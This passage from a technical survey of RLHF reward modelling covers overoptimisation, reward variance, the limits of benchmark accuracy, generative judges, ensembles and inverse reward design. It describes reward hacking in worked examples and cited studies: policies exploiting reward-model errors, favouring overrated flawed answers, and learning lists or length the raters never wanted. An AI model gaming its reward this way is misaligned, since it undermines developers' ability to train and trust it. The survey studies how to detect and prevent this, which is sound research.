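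If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same average true reward. Its enormous scores must come from errors in the proxy reward, and the KL penalty barely offsets them. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward. It shows only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, both the proxy reward and the drift from the reference policy would grow.

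They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the best policy's true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Scores on random token strings also looked roughly normal for the smaller reward model, but the results for the larger one were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to produce this string that a policy giving it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

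The heavy-tailed theorem therefore probably doesn't describe scalar reward models like these. It matters more for rewards that come directly from the world, such as a trading agent's profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping such a reward would remove the heavy tails, but also the agent's reason to avoid huge losses.

The reassuring theorem doesn't describe real reward models either. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Gao and colleagues shouldn't have seen the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the true reward, and an example adapted from theirs shows how this can make the true reward fall. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored exactly right.

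The average true reward is 0.74 among answers that score at least 1, but 0.34 among those that score at least 3. This is because answers with a true reward of 3 are very rare, while mediocre answers with an error that raises their score are fairly common. As the threshold rises further, the average slowly rises again, but only towards 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0). Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average true reward even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward.

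Dependence can do more damage if the errors are also heavy-tailed. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers, and selecting for a high score drives the true reward down to its minimum.

### Small average error, bad policy

A low average error on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy, for the same reason that good calibration doesn't: training changes how often each answer occurs. Suppose nearly all of the reference policy's answers have a true reward of 0 and score 0. One answer in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model mistakes for a strength, so it scores 10 when its true reward is −5. The average error is 0.0015, and only one test pair in 5,000 would include a flawed answer. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

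| Policy | Share of flawed answers | Average true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0 |
| Best at penalty 2 | 1.5% | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Best at penalty 1 | 69% | −3.4 | 5.7 |
| Best at penalty 0.5 | over 99.9% | −5.0 | 9.2 |

If every answer's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true reward, the policy with the highest average score has an average true reward within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This is because its average score can be at most $\varepsilon$ too high, and the best policy's can be at most $\varepsilon$ too low. Errors can add up over longer tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) restates a standard result for agents that earn a reward at every step and discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It shows that an error of $\varepsilon$ in each reward can shift the best achievable total by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.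 At $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is $100\varepsilon$.

Even then, the policy's behaviour can change abruptly while its value hardly changes. If two answers are almost equally good, a reward error of 0.01 can determine which one an unpenalised policy always gives, and the two may differ in ways that the reward doesn't measure. Xu proves that rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied makes its behaviour change smoothly with the reward, but also makes the policy somewhat less optimal. A KL penalty has a similar effect. With a penalty coefficient of 1, an error of 0.01 changes the odds between the two answers by only 1%.

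No developer can check the reward model's error on every possible answer, and the KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the average error stays small as the policy changes. If training makes no answer more than 1,000 times as likely, the average error can grow at most 1,000-fold. But limiting the KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of the ratios between the answers' new and old probabilities, not the largest ratio. In the example, the policy at penalty 1 gives flawed answers about 6,900 times as often as the reference policy does.

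The example puts the error where it does the most harm, and real errors may be less concentrated. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their combination of model size and training data. Their proxies all had the same design and the same source of labels. Raychev and colleagues compared judges of different designs and found that the more accurate judges were usually worse to train against.

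## Why a reward model suits one policy and fails another

Developers usually choose between reward models by their ranking accuracy on a benchmark, but the more accurate model may not train the better policy. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the general problem *objective mismatch*, a term from work on agents that learn to predict how their environment will change and then plan with those predictions. Training makes these agents' predictions accurate on average, but a plan may depend on a few predictions that hardly affect the average.

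RLHF has three separate objectives. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons, train the policy to get higher scores from it, and judge the policy by other tests, such as mathematics problems or users' opinions. Improving one does not necessarily improve the next. Lambert and Calandra, who argue this without new experiments, give the example of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program. Researchers have since trained policies against dozens of reward models to find out how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's performance.

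### Reward variance

A policy gradient update depends on how far each sampled answer's score is from the average. If all the answers a policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the scores rank those answers perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread by the *reward variance*:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

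Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The last expression is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

Suppose a policy gives each of three answers a third of the time and never gives any of the thousands of possible bad answers. A "narrow" reward model scores the three answers 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 and the bad ones near −1. It ranks every pair correctly. A "wide" reward model scores the three answers 0, 0.5 and 1 and puts the bad answers below them in random order. Most pairs contain two bad answers, so it ranks only about 50% of pairs correctly.

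The reward variance is 0.00007 for the narrow model and 0.17 for the wide one. The reward gaps between the three answers are 50 times larger under the wide model, so without a KL penalty the policy learns to prefer the best answer 50 times faster. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy can shift toward that answer. With a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the best answer 37% of the time under the narrow model and 99% of the time under the wide one.

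Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But the same multiplication would raise the variance of any reward model's scores, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A common scale set using a broad collection of answers doesn't help the narrow model, because the bad answers take up most of the range of scores.

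GRPO usually divides each prompt's scores by their spread, which restores the updates to full size but magnifies the reward model's errors just as much. If those errors are around 0.01, a full-sized update will often reinforce the wrong answer.

Low reward variance is also a problem when a program checks the answers. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. If the policy always succeeds or always fails, the variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, even if the checker is perfect.

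*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes filtering the mathematics data after each pass through it. The developers removed problems that the policy had solved every time or not at all. They returned a removed problem to the data with a probability of 10% if it was too hard and 1% if it was too easy. About 90% of the training samples then carried a useful signal. The right set of problems therefore depends on the policy and changes as the policy improves.

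### How slow training can get

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's score. Real training can take longer. In the example above, the minimum time is about 14 times longer for the narrow model, while the actual time is 50 times longer.

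When the variance is low, the gradient is small at the start and provably changes slowly, so the policy stays in a flat region for a long time. A small initial gradient alone would not prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began.

A second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward because it gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce. The other gives a high score to one good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly, so with 1,000 possible answers it may rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with this second model still raises the true reward quickly, in a time inversely proportional to how often the starting policy gives the good answer.

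At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

The third theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, a short reply and a worked example. One reward model scores only the short reply highly, and another scores only the worked example highly. A policy that sometimes writes short replies but practically never writes worked examples will improve quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second. The results are reversed for a policy with the opposite tendencies.

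The second and third theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, and all three assume exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes a weak signal harder to detect.

Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$ sampling.

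### Accuracy and variance in real training runs

To test the theory, the team trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the comparisons used the policy's own answers instead of answers from a public dataset. They also trained policies directly on ArmoRM's scores, and on a compressed version of those scores that kept the ranking of answers but shrank the differences between them.

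| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
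| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During roughly the first two passes through the data, training on a learned reward model could even raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the rise in the true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the dataset's answers. The negative signs mean little because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, including one that the team had designed to be perfectly accurate with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward best, with a correlation of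 0.94.

The advantage of the less accurate reward models was temporary. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained with them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

In a second experiment, the team trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies, as the theory predicts. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but this did not lead to a higher true reward. High variance makes training fast, but whether that training improves the true reward depends on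 the reward model's accuracy.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on which answers the policy is likely to give. Their analysis follows each answer's *logit*, the number that the policy exponentiates to get the answer's relative probability. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, the logit changes at this rate:

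$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Training makes an answer more likely only if the reward model scores it above the policy's current average, and the increase is proportional to how often the policy already gives that answer. The probability of a common answer of middling quality can therefore grow faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times faster.

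If there are many bad answers and each is rare, the best answer's probability falls to about 0.01% by the time the mediocre answer reaches 99%. The average reward is then 0.78, so the best answer still has an advantage of 0.22. But the policy produces it so rarely that its logit rises over 500 times more slowly than at the start, and training nearly stalls.

Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1. Only the best answer then scores above the average, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They saw the same pattern in simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1.

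Their classification covers these cases:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn to give the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling score and is likelier than the best one | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
| An answer's score is wrong but below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
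| The score is wrong for an answer the policy almost never gives | Benign for a limited amount of training |
| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

The limit on training time in the fourth row matters because the guarantee covers only answers whose starting probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. With typical values, the threshold is about one in a million for one unit of training time but only one in 24 billion for two. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a flaw found in one answer in 10,000 took over the best policy. An overrated answer that is harmless at first can become harmful if training runs long enough for the policy to find it.

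Whether the policy gets stuck on a mediocre answer also depends on how similar that answer is to the best one. If the two share features, learning the mediocre answer can make the best one more likely too. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best answer.

Shang and colleagues found signs of the trap in ordinary training. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once; one instruction, for example, was to begin the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only when the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only the easier one if it got partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. There were exceptions, and both rewards tended to work well when the instructions were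 about equally easy.

The team then used the theory to improve ranking accuracy as a measure. Their *harm-aware accuracy* ignores a ranking mistake if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against 13 public reward models, with three runs for each combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in the true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But even the improved measures had correlations below 0.4, and some were negative.

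This is strong evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone, because the test used many public reward models and measured accuracy on the prompts used for training. Accuracy on a general benchmark predicted the results much less well. The test used ArmoRM as the true reward, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, but the team saw similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT model as the judge.

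### A benchmark that predicts one use better than the other

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts and checked whether its scores predicted results in practice. Most of the prompts were unpublished requests from real users, so that reward models could not do well just by having seen them before. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

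The benchmark predicted reward models' performance in best-of-$n$ sampling well. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet gone through preference training, generated 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills.

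Even this figure depends partly on the policy. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right, which left fewer wrong answers for the reward models to screen out.

The team then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The results below are averages over different sets of tests, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

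| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage and prompts, but inaccurate | 3 | 42, 22 and 6 | 49.8, 39.7 and 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained only on other prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

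The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Among the nine well-matched reward models, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference to the resulting policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 56 on the benchmark, while the reward model that scored 69 produced a slightly worse policy.

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the Tulu policy. Weakening the KL penalty gave similar results. Llama Instruct and Tulu both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to limit the gains from PPO.

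These runs don't show why the mismatch matters. One possibility is that reward models slightly favour text from the language models they are built on, as Malik and colleagues found in a separate test. A policy built on a different language model might then raise its score by copying the favoured style instead of improving its answers. Another possibility is that a reward model built on the policy is better at separating the policy's likely answers, which gives a higher reward variance. It is also uncertain how general the effect is, because the runs used only five mismatched reward models and one policy.

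Best-of-$n$ and PPO can give different results for several reasons. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Each PPO update also changes which answers the policy gives next, so a small error can grow over thousands of updates. The policy can also reach answers that were never among the 16 that best-of-16 chooses from.

### Why the correlations differ between studies

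*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of the policy trained on it than Shang and colleagues did. Its experiment used ten reward models trained on the same comparisons, each with a different share of the labels reversed. Each model then served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs to compare.

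For each pair, they calculated the policy's improvement from training on the proxy as a fraction of the improvement available from training on the true reward. They call the shortfall *policy regret*. The rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

These reward models shared a base model and a dataset, so they differed mainly in how noisy their labels were. Public reward models also differ in base models, prompts and biases, which may explain why Shang and colleagues found weaker correlations.

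Accuracy would predict the result exactly if independent, normally distributed error were the only problem. At 75% accuracy, half the gain in proxy reward would be real, and at 83%, three quarters would be. Wen and colleagues found reward models that did not fit this relationship. Under heavier best-of-$n$ selection, the true reward held steady for some pairs of similar accuracy and fell for others.

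The most useful test comparisons also depended on the method. For best-of-$n$, the most useful test was whether the reward model could tell middling answers from poor ones. For PPO, which moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, testing whether the reward model could tell good answers from middling ones was more useful. Expected calibration error was barely predictive, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-$n$ and 0.06 for PPO.

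Testing on the policy's own answers raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-$n$. Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models with high accuracy on dataset answers but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained poor policies. The two findings are compatible because Razin and colleagues deliberately trained reward models on different kinds of answers, so accuracy on one kind could rise while accuracy on the other fell. Random label noise probably lowers accuracy on both.

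### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so developers can check those as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, and the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easier to read. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of becoming more considerate.

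The team compared two generative reward models whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

| Benchmark | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, reward model whose policy improved | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, reward model whose policy collapsed |
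|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues then counted a judgement as correct only if both the verdict and the reasons were right. Across the reward models they used for training, this stricter measure correlated with the policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy on the verdict alone.

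Correlations that high are unlikely to hold for reward models in general. The comparison included only a few reward models. Several were variants of the same Qwen models, and the team had trained two of the reward models to do well on the stricter measure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and also decided whether the reward models' reasons matched them. A reward model's written reasons may also not be what determined its verdict.

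However, training the reward model on reasons did improve the policies. When the team trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model by rewarding only correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they required correct reasons too, that share fell to 29.2%. The policy averaged 53.9 across eight tests before training, 59.4 after training with the verdict-only reward model, and 61.7 after training with the one that also required correct reasons.

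*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a similar benefit from people's written comments. Four language models judged the policies, and the policy trained with the comment-based reward model beat the one trained with the verdict-only reward model by an average of 12.9%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

A generative reward model can also provide more information by comparing the policy's answers with one another. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, using a reward model with 235 billion parameters. Direct comparison may reveal differences between similar answers that separate ratings would miss, but a group of eight answers requires 28 comparisons.

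### Whether accuracy is at least necessary

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it. Their three inaccurate reward models support the claim that it is necessary. The worst one lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0, and none of the three did as well as the nine accurate, well-matched ones. Razin and colleagues' high-variance public reward model also shows that a fast rise in score is of little use when the scores are wrong.

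A reward model can rank nearly every pair of answers wrongly and still train a policy well if it gives the highest score to a good answer that the policy sometimes produces. This is unlikely in practice, but it shows that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the policy gives and those that training will make more common. Benchmark accuracy is useful to the extent that it reflects accuracy on those answers.

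In the PPO experiments, the benchmark was good for ruling out poor reward models but not for choosing among the rest. Once a reward model well matched to the policy scored about 50, another 19 points brought no visible improvement in the trained policy. A developer can learn more by sampling answers from the policy, checking whether the reward model separates good ones from mediocre ones, and running a short trial of the training.

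Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model. The resulting reward model fits the policy as it is before training, but the policy's likely answers begin to change with the first update.

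## Keeping the prediction valid as the policy changes

A reward model learns from answers that earlier models gave, but it then has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing during training. Statisticians call this mismatch *distribution shift*. Developers can estimate how uncertain each score is and steer the policy away from answers with uncertain scores. They can also keep updating the reward model with data on the policy's latest answers.

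### Equal accuracy, different scores

To see how much the shift matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained 25 reward models on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. At 3 billion parameters, the reward models ranked 71.4% of held-out pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

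The reward models differed much more when they were used to choose among a policy's answers. Two reward models built on different copies of T5 picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably between summaries with nearly equal scores. But the summary a reward model picked got higher scores from others built on the same copy of T5 than from those built on different copies, which suggests that each copy passes its own errors on to the reward models built on it.

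As reinforcement learning trained a policy against one reward model, different reward models ranked its answers less similarly, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The original comparisons only partly determine the scores of new answers, and accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal this.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models with equal accuracy score an answer very differently, at least some of those scores must be wrong. An *ensemble* uses this as a measure of doubt. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons, usually changing only the random seed, and combine their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ by one of these rules:

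$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{spread}}=\bar r-\lambda s$$

Here $s$ measures the spread of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that spread counts against an answer. The example below uses three reward models, the standard deviation for $s$, and $\lambda=1$.

| Answer | True reward | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
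| Sound | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flawed, overrated by one reward model | 0.0 | 4.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Flawed, overrated by all three | 0.0 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The mean score ranks both flawed answers above the sound one. Taking the minimum or penalizing the spread catches the error that only one reward model makes, but not the error that all three share.

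The cautious rules also require the reward models' scores to share a zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't set. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, the minimum will never come from that model, and the spread will be large even when all the models rank the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$. The penalty pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero, which gives all the reward models roughly the same level.

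### How much ensembles help

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five small reward models. Their spread penalty used the variance of the five models' scores.

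With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by as much as 70–75% when they were noisy. The gold score never fell when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or penalized their spread, even when the system chose from 12,500 answers. It did fall when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy.

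PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when the team added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the fall in gold score, which also limited the improvement. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty on its own worked much like stopping early, so the ensemble seems to provide a benefit that the penalty alone does not.

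The variance of the reward models' scores supports this reading. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. The policy trained with the penalty largely avoided answers on which the reward models disagreed. Four or five reward models were enough, and ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data.

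Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human comparisons. They compared ensembles whose five members came from one pretrained copy of T5 with ensembles whose members came from five different copies. In best-of-$n$ sampling on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original policy's this often:

| Source of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
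| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one pretrained copy, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from different copies, mean score | 90.0% |

The ordering was similar in reinforcement learning, where overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles whose members came from different copies. The choice of rule made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

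### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Even the most varied ensembles fail to prevent some undesirable behavior in the policy. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since summaries with less information contain fewer mistakes.

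The raters had shown no preference for lists, so the reward models must have learned to favor them some other way. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research that found ensemble members differ most near the boundary between two classes and too little far from the training data. Training the policy moves its outputs far from that data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Members that share a pretrained base are especially likely to do this because they start from the same representation of text. Pretraining with different random seeds makes the representations less alike, but the copies of T5 still had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same corpus.

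This may explain why the two studies disagree. Coste and colleagues' noisy labels were random, and random errors tend to affect reward models differently, so an ensemble can detect them. When the models share an error, such as overrating lists, their scores stay close together and the estimated uncertainty stays low.

Ensembles also require more computation, because every member has to score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear heads on one shared network, which adds almost no computation, and reports less overoptimisation than with a single reward model. But because the heads share the rest of the network, they can differ only in how they weigh the same features. An overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the network, worked better than ensembles of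 heads. This fits the evidence that variety among the members matters more than their number.

### Planning for the worst reward or the worst regret

Taking the minimum is a simple form of *pessimistic* optimisation, which trains the policy for the worst reward function that is still plausible. This can be too cautious, as Wang and colleagues found when it did worse than ordinary PPO.

They propose minimising the worst-case *regret* instead. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of plausible reward functions, the regret of a policy on one prompt is

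$$\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\Big[\max_y s(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)]\Big]$$

The bracket compares the policy with the best policy for the same reward function. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that score 1 and 0, and the errors in the two scores add up to at most 1.5.

| How often the policy gives the higher-scoring answer | Worst average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 1.25 |
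| 83% | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The average reward is lowest when the whole error falls on the answer that the policy gives most often. Giving both answers equally often protects best against this, but it ignores the scores. If the scores are right, or too low for the better answer, that policy gets much less reward than it could. Minimising regret accounts for this loss and produces the policy in the middle row. If the errors totalled at most 1, the regret-minimising policy would always give the higher-scoring answer. As that limit grows, the policy moves towards an even split.

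Wang and colleagues turn this into a modified GRPO that adds a bonus for high-scoring answers that are improbable under the current policy. The objective has no KL penalty, though one version uses the policy's drift from the reference policy to set how much error to allow for.

The exact solution assumes that the policy can choose its answers to each prompt independently, which a real language model can't do. A more serious limitation is that, for a given prompt, the method treats an error as equally plausible on every answer, even though the scores are least reliable on answers unlike the training data.

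### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already suggested how doubt about a reward could depend on what the training data covered. In its example, an engineer writes a reward by hand for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The engineer doesn't think of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the reward may drive straight through lava when it later meets some.

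Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, to be read in the light of the environment that the engineer had in mind. It assumes that people tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde r)}\big[r^*(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the stated reward, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $\xi$ is a run of the robot in the training environment. The constant $\beta$ expresses how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward. The training environment had no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that doesn't. The stated reward therefore leaves the value of lava as uncertain as it was at the start. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward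 will drive around the lava.

In simulated grid worlds, robots entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when they followed the stated reward literally. Both approaches did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known terrain type. The literal approach did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. Inference became harder for inverse reward design because the behaviour it used was planned on the classifier's labels, which are a nonlinear transformation of the raw observations.

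Planning for the worst case again required a common zero point for rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and the reward for typical behaviour in the training environment worked best. They also note that a robot this cautious would avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

The same approach would treat a learned reward model's scores as informative only about the kinds of answer that raters had compared. This is hard in practice. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the inference requires knowing which rewards the designer could have chosen and what behaviour each would produce. It also requires a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it.

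None of these is readily available for a language model. Nobody picks a reward model's weights from a list of options. It takes a full run of reinforcement learning to find out what behaviour an alternative reward model would produce. The prior must also give some probability to a reward function close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of a few dozen features at most, but there is no comparable list of everything that makes an answer good.

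An ensemble is a rough substitute, since its members are a handful of reward functions that all fit the comparisons. Ideally, their scores would differ widely on responses unlike those compared, as the possible values of lava do. The policies that learned to write lists show that the scores often stay close together on such responses.

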